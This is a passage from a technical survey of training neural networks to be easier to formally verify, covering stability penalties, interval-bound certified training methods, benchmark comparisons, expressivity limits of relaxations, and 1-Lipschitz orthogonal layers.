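For larger input changes on MNIST, the RS loss raised certified accuracy from 86.45 to 89.79 per cent at a radius of 0.2, and from 77.99 to 80.68 per cent at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, certified accuracy rose only slightly, from 45.53 to 45.93 per cent, while test accuracy fell from 64.64 to 61.12 per cent.

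At 8/255, certified accuracy almost tripled with the RS loss, from 7.09 to 20.27 per cent, but test accuracy dropped by ten points, to 40.45 per cent. The verifier found counterexamples showing that at most 22.74 per cent of the images could be robust. For the network trained without the RS loss, attacks put that limit at 31.28 per cent. The network trained with the RS loss may therefore have been robust on fewer images, with the verifier able to prove robustness for a larger share of them.

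Larger networks remained harder to verify. Xiao and colleagues trained a larger network for MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and the verifier ran out of time on 24 per cent of the images they checked. The larger network's certified accuracy was 59.60 per cent, compared with 80.68 per cent for the smaller one, although it classified slightly more images correctly. Some questions also took the verifier a long time despite having few on/off variables, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why.

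### Comparing neurons at nearby inputs

The RS loss depends on bounds computed for one radius. If engineers want a proof for a different radius, the bounds change and neurons that were stable may become unstable. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs no bounds. It trains each neuron to stay in the same state, on or off, when the input changes slightly.

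For each training image x, the method picks a random image x′ within the allowed radius. It then adjusts x′ in several small steps (ten in the experiments) to make the neurons behave as differently as possible from the way they behave at x. Finally it updates the weights to reduce

classification error at x − β · consistency(x, x′),

where β sets how much consistency matters. Simply counting the neurons that keep their state would again give gradient descent nothing to work with. Instead, the method treats the neuron inputs in each hidden layer as a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors for x and x′. It gives smaller layers more weight, since Liu and colleagues expect heavy constraints on the large middle layers to limit what the network can learn. For the output layer, it penalises differences between the two sets of class probabilities.

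The cosine is only a rough substitute for stability. Suppose two neurons have inputs 10 and 0.1 at x, and 10 and −0.1 at x′. The second neuron switches off at x′, yet the cosine between the two input vectors is 0.9998. The method also uses only one x′ per image at each step, so it can't guarantee that any neuron is stable. This doesn't affect the soundness of the eventual proof, because the verifier computes its own bounds afterwards.

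Liu and colleagues compared their method with the RS loss and with two standard forms of adversarial training, Madry and TRADES. They checked the networks with α,β-CROWN. The table shows the largest MNIST network, with 1.9 million parameters, trained for a radius of 0.3 and checked on 1,000 images at a radius of 0.2, with two minutes for each:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Images proved robust | Average time (s) |
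|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 99.3% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 113.0 |
| TRADES | 99.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 111.8 |
| RS loss | 99.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 113.1 |
| Consistency | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 68.4 |
| RS loss and consistency | 98.8% | 78.9% | 88.5% | 15.8 |

The combination did best by a wide margin. At a radius of 0.3, the verifier proved 38.9 per cent for the combination but nothing for any of the four methods alone, even though more than half the neurons in the consistency network were stable. The RS loss alone probably did poorly partly because Liu and colleagues kept the settings from 2018, which Xiao and colleagues had chosen for much smaller networks.

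On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues made the comparison fairer by adjusting each method until the test accuracies were similar. The consistency method's advantage was mainly in larger networks. In the largest network, at about 77 to 78 per cent accuracy and a radius of 2/255, the verifier proved 51 of 200 images for the consistency method, 11 for TRADES, 5 for the RS loss and 2 for Madry. In the smallest network, at about 69 per cent accuracy, it proved 92 images for the consistency method and 89 for the RS loss.

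Even there, making the network easier to verify meant a large loss of accuracy. Ordinary training gave the largest network 84.2 per cent accuracy. When Liu and colleagues kept the consistency network's accuracy within one point of that, the verifier proved only 2 of the 200 images.

Raising β does not increase the number of proofs indefinitely. In a test with 50 images on the smallest network, β = 3 gave 70.0 per cent accuracy and proofs for 34 per cent of the images. Raising β to 9 increased the share of stable neurons from 60.9 to 74.3 per cent and halved the average time, but accuracy fell to 66.0 per cent and the verifier found proofs for slightly fewer images.

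### Measuring the distance to stability

Tsay (2026) applies the same idea to optimization in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*. Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a slow simulation, then search for the input that gives the lowest output. This search leads to the same kind of mixed-integer program as verification. It covers the whole range of inputs, as in the motor example, not just small neighbourhoods around particular images.

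Tsay replaces the RS loss with the distance to stability, which is zero for a stable neuron and the smaller of −l and u for an unstable one. For h1 it is 0.5, the amount by which its bias must rise for the neuron to become stable. The advantage is clearest for neurons that are far from stable. With l = −3 and u = 3, the slope of the RS loss is about a millionth, so training hardly moves the neuron. The distance penalty has the same slope however far the neuron is from stable.

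A second penalty applies to the average width of the neurons' input ranges. A third applies to the gap between the network's true output and the bound the solver gets when it lets the on/off variables take fractional values. In the motor example at x = −0.5, this gap is 0.375 for h1, because its true value is 0 but the chord allows values up to 0.375.

Tsay tested these penalties on three mathematical functions. The results below are for a hilly function called Peaks and a network with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Every penalty has a weight of 0.001. The last column gives the prediction error relative to a network without a penalty, averaged over all three functions.

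| Penalty | Unstable neurons (of 125) | Solving time (s) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
| RS loss | 115 | 1,774 | 1.00 |
| Distance to stability | 67 | 0.6 | 1.34 |
| Range width | 65 | 0.2 | 1.75 |
| Solver gap | 125 | 124 | 2.17 |
| Range width and solver gap | 59 | 0.1 | 3.75 |

The distance penalty clearly beat the RS loss here, but two penalties with the same weight can affect training by different amounts. The RS loss didn't reduce accuracy, so giving it a larger weight might have narrowed the gap. At a tenth of the weight, the distance and width penalties reduced the prediction error, by about a fifth in networks of this depth.

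The solver-gap penalty left every neuron unstable, yet the solver finished in about two minutes. The number of unstable neurons limits only how many cases a solver might have to examine in the worst case, and tight bounds let it discard most of them without examining them. This may partly explain the puzzle that Xiao and colleagues reported. The solver-gap penalty also slowed training the most, making it about five to eleven times slower, because it solves a linear program at every step. The distance and width penalties at most roughly tripled the training time.

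### Changing a network that is already trained

If retraining isn't possible, for instance because the training data is no longer available, engineers can still prune small weights, or run the network on sample inputs and prune neurons that rarely change state. They can also use an optimisation program to find, layer by layer, the sparsest weights that keep the network accurate. Liu and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation for large networks, and that any repair after training is limited to what the network already contains. They also describe linearity grafting, which replaces unstable neurons with linear ones.

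In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues adapted earlier methods and developed new ones to make neurons more stable. One of them, bias shaping, adjusts the biases of unstable neurons during training, much as in the motor example. They report several-fold gains in verifier performance without losing accuracy.

After any of these changes, engineers must deploy the modified network they verified, not the original. With h1's bias at 0.85, for example, making h1 linear lowers the output at x = −1 from 3 to 2.85, so the modified network would satisfy an upper limit of 2.9 that the original violates.

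### When a quick answer is a bad sign

Average verification time can be misleading, because a verifier also finishes quickly when it finds a counterexample. For Liu and colleagues' smallest CIFAR-10 network, the verifier averaged 49.6 seconds per image after ordinary training and 54.4 seconds after training for consistency. The ordinary network was quicker to check because attacks broke it so easily. The verifier proved it robust on only 1 of 200 images, compared with 66 for the network trained for consistency.

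Lin and colleagues count an image as verified whenever their tool finishes in time, whether it proves the network robust on that image or finds a successful attack. A network that is easy to attack could therefore score well, so they measure resistance to attacks separately. Engineers comparing training methods should compare both the number of completed proofs and test accuracy, and use verification times only to compare networks that do similarly well on both.

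Making neurons stable can reduce accuracy because a network whose neurons are all stable over a set of inputs is linear on that set. In the motor example, a bias of 1 makes both neurons stable over the whole input range, so the network returns 3 for every x, which makes it trivial to verify but useless as a controller. Requiring stability is less restrictive for local robustness, since a neuron can be on throughout the neighbourhood of one image and off throughout that of another. However, the loss of accuracy grows with the radius, because the network has to be nearly linear over larger neighbourhoods.

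Neurons that training has switched off for every input are a particular concern for systems that keep learning. With a bias of −1, h1 outputs zero for every x in [−1, 1]. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the output, so ordinary gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Later learning cannot reactivate the neuron unless the inputs leave their old range or some other change to the network raises its input above zero. A network with many such neurons is easy to verify but has less capacity for new tasks.

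Updates can also undo the stability. With a bias of exactly 1, h1 has l = 0, so lowering the bias even slightly makes it unstable again. The distance penalty is already zero at that point, so it does not push the bias any higher. The RS loss still does, since it falls from −0.76 to −0.98 if the bias rises to 1.5. A margin above 1 could also make old proofs easier to reuse, as *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found more scope for sharing proofs in nearly all cases where more neurons stayed stable across the problems involved. Engineers would need to keep the penalty in the loss each time they retrain the network, or the next version may again be too slow to verify.

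## Training on the verifier's own bounds

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss, which is a more direct way to make proofs easier than encouraging stable neurons or small weights. At each training step, bound propagation computes an upper bound on the network's loss over all allowed changes to the input, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Bound propagation consists of additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so a computer can differentiate the bounds in the same way as the network.

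### The worst-case loss and two bounds on it

A classifier computes one score per class, known as a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy. For logits z and correct class y, this is

L(z, y) = ln(1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes i. The loss is close to zero when the correct logit is far above the others. For a robust network, what matters is the loss at the worst input within the radius δ:

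L*(x, y) = the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within δ of x.

Computing L* exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods approximate it. An attack finds one allowed input, x_adv, and the loss there is a lower bound on L*, the maximum loss over all allowed inputs. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the allowed box whenever it leaves. Adversarial training minimises this lower bound, which may be low only because the attack missed an input with a higher loss.

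Bound propagation gives an upper bound. The cross-entropy rises with every wrong logit and falls with the correct one. So if we combine the lower bound of the correct logit with the upper bounds of the wrong ones, no allowed input can have a higher loss:

L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ L*(x, y) ≤ L(worst-case logits, y).

If the right-hand side is below ln 2 (about 0.693), every wrong logit stays below the correct one, so the network is provably robust at x.

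Interval bound propagation is simplest to write with a centre c and a radius r for each neuron instead of two end points. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

- new centre = Wc + b
- new radius = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to c − r and c + r, then takes the midpoint and half the width of the result. In the motor example, the input has centre 0 and radius 1. After the ReLUs, h1 has centre and radius 0.75, while h2 has centre 2 and radius 1. The output y therefore has centre 2.75 and radius 1.75, which gives the same upper bound as before, 4.5. All this costs little more than two ordinary passes through the network. But the absolute values discard every cancellation between positive and negative weights.

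### One loss worked by hand

Suppose the motor network's two hidden neurons now feed a classifier with logits z_A = h1 + h2 and z_B = h1 for classes A and B. The training input is x = 0, its correct class is A, and δ = 1.

We know that h1 lies between 0 and 1.5 and h2 between 1 and 3. So z_A lies between 1 and 4.5, and z_B between 0 and 1.5. The worst-case logits are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, which gives a loss of ln(1 + e^0.5) = 0.974. The table compares this with the loss at particular inputs:

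| Where the loss comes from | z_A | z_B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, x = 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.127 |
| An attack that stops at x = 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.220 |
| True worst case, x = 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.313 |
| Interval bounds | 1 | 1.5 | 0.974 |

The network is robust, since 0.313 is below 0.693, but these intervals don't prove it. The bound on z_A assumes h1 = 0, while the bound on z_B assumes h1 = 1.5. Subtracting the logits before bounding them avoids this contradiction. The difference z_A − z_B is h2, which is at least 1, so the bound on the loss becomes 0.313, exactly the true worst case. Certified training normally bounds the logit differences for this reason, but doing so removes only the slack from the last layer.

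### Sound bounds: linear programs, intervals and a mixture

Wong and Kolter published one of the first certified training methods in 2018. They enclosed each unstable ReLU in a triangle, with the chord above and the lines 0 and z below. The smallest logit difference under this relaxation is the minimum of a linear program. Solving a linear program for every image at every training step would be far too slow, so they used the program's dual. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a number no larger than the minimum, so they could get a sound bound from a decent feasible guess without solving either program.

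Their guess comes from one backward pass. It starts with the weights of the logit difference and multiplies by the weights of each earlier layer in turn. At a neuron that is always off it multiplies by 0, and at an unstable neuron with input range [l, u] by s = u/(u − l). If v is the vector that arrives at the input, then

smallest logit difference ≥ v·x − δ Σ|v_i| + constants,

where the constants collect the biases and a correction for unstable neurons. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, write the equivalent relaxation as sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s(z − l). For h1 in the motor example s is 0.75, so the original output y is at least 2.375 − 0.25x, and never less than 2.125. The true minimum is 2.5, and intervals give only 1. The drawback is cost, because the method needs l and u for every hidden neuron first, and each of these needs a backward pass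 of its own.

Gowal and colleagues used plain intervals throughout, also in 2018. This was much cheaper but hard to start, because with random initial weights the intervals swell from layer to layer and the loss says little about the data. They therefore raised the radius gradually from zero to its target and minimised

κ·L(original input) + (1 − κ)·L(interval bounds),

with κ falling from 1 to 0 over the same period. This took hundreds of passes through the training data, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Shi and colleagues shortened it in 2021 with smaller initial weights, an extra penalty and layers that rescale the neurons' inputs. Later researchers often dropped κ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that it was one of the most influential settings, and that IBP did better when training spent more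 time on the ordinary loss.

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses intervals for the hidden neurons and a backward pass with linear bounds only for the output. During the ramp-up it moves from these linear bounds to intervals:

β·(linear bound) + (1 − β)·(interval bound), with β falling from 1 to 0.

A weighted average of two valid bounds is also valid, so the loss remains an upper bound. The linear bounds help most early in training, when the intervals are widest. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class separately, which divides the computation by the number of classes. Ending with pure intervals isn't always best. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues got the best results with a high final β at a radius of 2/255, but with a β close to zero at 8/255.

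### Losses that give up soundness

IBP produces networks that are easy to verify but much less accurate, because the weights have to keep the intervals narrow over the whole box. Newer methods replace the upper bound with a smaller number that may lie below the true worst case, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low. The final certificate is still sound, because a separate verifier computes valid bounds after training.

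SABR (2023) computes intervals for only a small part of the box:

1. Run an attack to find a bad input.
2. Place a box of radius λδ around it, with λ between 0 and 1, and shift this box if necessary so that it stays inside the original one.
3. Compute the IBP loss on the small box.

If the attack on the classifier above reaches x = 1, and λ is 0.2, the small box runs from 0.6 to 1, so z_A is at least 2.1 and z_B is at most 1.5. The loss is 0.437 instead of 0.974, even with separate intervals for the two logits. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also multiplies the intervals at each ReLU by a constant below 1.

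TAPS, from the same year, splits the network into two parts, as Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) explain in *CTBENCH*. IBP propagates the box through the first part, and a PGD attack then searches the resulting box for the worst input to the second part. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

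MTL-IBP (2024) is simpler. It averages the two bounds on the loss:

(1 − α)·L(f(x_adv), y) + α·L(interval bounds).

With α = 0.1 and the attack that stopped at x = 0.6, this gives 0.9 × 0.220 + 0.1 × 0.974 = 0.296, which is below the true worst case of 0.313. CC-IBP, a similar loss, averages the logit differences before computing the loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that a single parameter moves each of these losses continuously from the attack's lower bound to the verifier's upper bound, so engineers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to trade for provability. SABR has the same property, because its small box can grow from a point to the full box.

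Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is accurate but very hard to verify. De Palma's CC-Dist extends CC-IBP by penalising differences between the student's and the teacher's activations just before the last layer. AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares the class probabilities instead:

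(1 − α)·KL(teacher at x, student at x_adv) + α·L(interval bounds),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. An ordinary adversarial loss always rewards a larger gap between the logits, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target.

Only a little of the interval loss is needed. Melis and colleagues tried values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object. As they lowered α, ordinary accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply once the intervals had too little influence.

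### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Tighter bounds are better for verification, and one would expect them to be better for training too. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small MNIST network with each of five kinds of bound, then certified it with the same bound, using a radius of 0.3. They measured each bound's tightness on a single ordinarily trained network by how many images the bound could certify over a range of radii, so a higher number means a tighter bound.

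| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable neurons) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the move to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with the loosest bound worked best. But a strictly tighter bound certifies every network and image that a looser one does, so the best network for the tighter bound must be at least as good. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find it. Jovanović and colleagues suggest two reasons.

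Some bounds jump as the weights change. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either 0 or its input z, whichever fits better. When w is slightly below zero, CROWN uses 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w rises slightly above zero, CROWN switches to z and the lower bound falls to about 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The gradient does not indicate that such a drop is near, and gradient descent may not recover from it.

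Tight bounds can also depend on the weights in a very complicated way. If the first layer's weights shift along a line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. Wong and Kolter's bounds contain the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, so these bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree multiplies from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Functions like this can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

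Five relaxations are a small sample, and they differ in several ways at once, so the most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP, either smoothly or with artificial jumps. The version with jumps was always tighter. At a moderate amount of loosening, the smooth version reached 80.0 per cent certified accuracy, while the version with jumps reached 81.8 per cent with a few jumps but only 57.0 per cent with very many. Enough discontinuities can therefore outweigh an advantage in tightness.

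In the same experiment, loosening the smooth version much further cut its certified accuracy to 13.4 per cent, so looseness isn't useful in itself. The paradox also gives no reason to verify finished networks with loose bounds, since no gradient has to pass through a verifier after training. Better optimisation may make the paradox disappear. Balauca and colleagues have tried smoothing the loss so that training can use tight bounds, though Mao, Balauca and Vechev still regarded intervals as the most effective choice in CTBENCH.

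### What interval training does to the weights

IBP gives loose bounds on ordinary networks, but training with it changes the network so that the bounds become tighter. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study this in networks without ReLUs, where they can calculate the exact bounds. For two layers with weights W1 and W2 and an input radius r, the exact output radius is |W2W1|r, while IBP gives |W2||W1|r. They call the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius the propagation tightness, which is 1 when IBP is exact.

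In the motor example, x cancels out of y to the right of x = −0.5, so the exact radius there is zero. IBP adds the absolute values and gets 2r, so the tightness is 0.

IBP is exact in a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Non-negative weights meet this condition, which is the idea behind the T4V method of Lin and colleagues, but other patterns do too. The condition is still very restrictive. If a network that meets it has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs relating inputs to outputs can be chosen freely, and these determine the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100. This limits which inputs can count for and against each class, which helps explain the loss of accuracy.

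With random initial weights, tightness falls exponentially with depth, which helps explain why IBP training has to start gradually. IBP training then raises tightness close to 1. Methods that propagate smaller boxes raise it less, and training without intervals hardly raises it. Mao and colleagues also found that certified accuracy improved with width but not with depth.

But a proof doesn't require high tightness. In the CTBENCH experiments at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had tightness close to zero. The verifier made up for the loose intervals with better bounds and branching. At large radii, the relationship was less clear.

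IBP also switches neurons off, since an inactive neuron adds no width to the bounds. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP but were still more accurate. At a radius of 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP did.

### Which functions the bounds can handle

In principle, interval bounds don't rule out accurate networks. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error ε > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within ε of the function's true range on every box. So if some continuous classifier is robust with a margin to spare, IBP can certify some network on the same inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this network has a practical size or that training will find it.

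IBP cannot always give exact bounds. For example, the function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, IBP gives each term the range 0 to 1 and the sum the range 0 to 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that every ReLU network that computes |x| has inexact IBP bounds on some interval.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked whether tighter bounds have the same limitation. They considered functions made of straight pieces:

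- With one input, IBP can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls.
- Also with one input, linear bounds such as CROWN's can be exact for every convex function, including |x|.
- With several inputs, no relaxation that treats each neuron separately can be exact for all convex functions, even if they also only rise.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing the maximum of two numbers gives exact bounds on every box, even with the full triangle relaxation of each ReLU. For example, max(x, y) can be written as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the chord above the ReLU gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

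Such a network can still be verified. If the verifier splits on the neuron in the example, the output is x in one case and y in the other, and both are at most 1. A classifier also doesn't need exact bounds on every box, since the correct logit only has to stay the largest on the boxes around real images. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what certified accuracy is achievable on CIFAR-10. These results also concern a network with a fixed number of steps. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) addresses the separate problem of how intervals grow as a recurrent network reads longer inputs.

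### Results on the standard benchmarks

Published results are hard to compare, because researchers have used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with every method, tuned each one systematically and used one verifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Each cell shows ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent:

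| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50 / – | 99.50 / – | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 99.47 / ≈0 | 99.43 / ≈0 | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
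| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The zeros for adversarial training are based on only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could certify in time. De Palma checked 500 images for each of his adversarially trained teachers. On CIFAR-10 the verifier certified 1.2 per cent at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but on TinyImageNet it certified 17.4 per cent. Certified training therefore still has an advantage on TinyImageNet, but a smaller one than the table shows.

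The newer methods clearly beat IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, most of their earlier lead in certified accuracy disappeared once IBP was tuned equally well.

Results from 2026 continue this pattern. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the older methods with an automatic search that looked for good combinations of both accuracies. The table lists one of their networks for each method and radius, next to the two methods that use teachers:

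| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, retuned | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

On TinyImageNet, tuning improved SABR's certified accuracy by almost eight points, more than most new methods have gained over their predecessors. At 8/255, AD-CERT is only about half a point ahead of IBP, a method from 2018, and repeated training runs with different random seeds can vary by that much. On MNIST, AD-CERT's certified accuracies of 98.53 and 93.98 per cent exceed the best CTBENCH figures by a few hundredths of a point.

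Comparisons between new methods also need care. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80 per cent, against 65.20 for AD-CERT. De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43, so most of the gap between the two methods probably comes from the choice of teacher and settings.

Many of these figures are also somewhat too high because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, both kinds of accuracy were almost always lower.

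*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) is weak evidence against certified training, because its numbers can't all be right. It reports that IBP training gave about 1 per cent verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.006, compared with 67 per cent for adversarial training, using a small recursive network and 512 images per radius. On MNIST, however, the verified share for the IBP network rises from 18 per cent at a radius of 0.01 to 78 per cent at 0.08, although any image robust at 0.08 is also robust at 0.01. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reaches 94 per cent at the smallest radius, which is higher than the ordinary accuracy of CTBENCH's much larger network without any robust training.

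### Does the method or the problem cost accuracy?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary accuracy falls from 91 per cent to 79 per cent with adversarial training, and to 54 per cent with MTL-IBP. Training for robustness accounts for roughly a third of the total loss, and making the robustness provable accounts for the rest. At 2/255, the two steps lower accuracy by about three and ten points respectively.

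Better verifiers would recover little of this. They can't change ordinary accuracy, and attacks on the MTL-IBP networks show that a better verifier could raise those networks' certified accuracy by at most 0.6 points at 8/255 and 3.3 points at 2/255. Any larger improvement has to come from training or network design.

The problem itself must sometimes limit how robust a classifier can be. If two images of different classes differ by no more than 2δ in every pixel, some image lies within δ of both, and no classifier can be robust at both originals. Some images also seem harder than others. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the verifier failed to certify 452 of the 10,000 test images for any of six CTBENCH networks. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be zero. But all six methods rely on intervals, so the shared failures could reflect a weakness of intervals as easily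 as a property of the images.

There is stronger evidence that the training methods cause part of the accuracy loss. Retuning CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 raised its ordinary accuracy from 67.60 to 76.33 per cent and its certified accuracy from 57.11 to 60.94 per cent. At 8/255, SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 54.84 per cent ordinary and 40.39 per cent certified accuracy. That is almost five points more certified accuracy than any ReLU network in the tables, so those networks have not reached the highest certified accuracy possible. At 2/255, though, SortNet certifies only 56.94 per cent, about level with the CTBENCH figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP and at least four points below the newer methods. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss a better method could remove.

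### The cost of proving it again

For a network that keeps changing, the best method also depends on how much time each proof can take. Kaulen and colleagues retrained four networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the settings from earlier papers and checked them with CROWN, without any branching:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified without branching |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% |
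| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% |

This reverses the usual order. The original papers report about 63 per cent certified accuracy for MTL-IBP and SABR, but only with a verifier that branches. An engineer with a fraction of a second per proof might therefore prefer IBP or CROWN-IBP, even though ordinary accuracy would be some 12 points lower. MTL-IBP or SABR would be the better choice for an engineer with a month between releases.

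Branching doesn't need as much time as researchers usually allow. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for this benchmark, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs between the two accuracies unchanged. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

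Engineers have to keep the interval loss in every retraining run, as they do with the stability penalties, or the share of inputs they can certify may fall. They still have to verify each new version. To cover many versions with one proof, they would have to put intervals around the weights as well as the inputs.

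## Architectures that keep a guarantee whatever the weights

Certified training produces weights that a verifier can handle, but the next update may undo that. For a few properties, engineers can instead design the network so that it has the property whatever its weights are. Gradient descent can then change the weights freely without anyone having to prove the property again. The most studied of these properties is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

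### Limiting how fast the output changes

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. Here ‖·‖ is the L2 norm, which measures straight-line distance. In the motor example with w = 1, the output's steepest slope is 1, so the constant is 1. With w = 2.2, the constant is 2.2, because the output has that slope once x passes 2 and h2 switches off. The constant of an ordinary network can therefore change with every update.

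A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. In the motor example with w = 1, each linear layer has constant √2, so the product is 2, twice the true value. For deep networks, the product is often far above the true constant. But if no layer's constant exceeds 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

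One way to keep a layer at 1 is to divide its weights by their stretch factor. The drawback is that directions the layer stretches less then shrink. If each layer halves vectors in some direction, ten layers shrink them about a thousandfold. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute the weights W of each layer from another matrix V:

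W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a reflection, so it changes no lengths. Training adjusts V and never touches W directly. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). If a gradient step moves V to (1, 3), the rows become (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8), and W is still orthogonal. The formula works for every V with linearly independent columns, which for a single column means any V except zero. By contrast, if a gradient step had changed W itself, say by raising 0.6 to 0.9, the layer would stretch the vector (1, 0) by a factor of 1.2.

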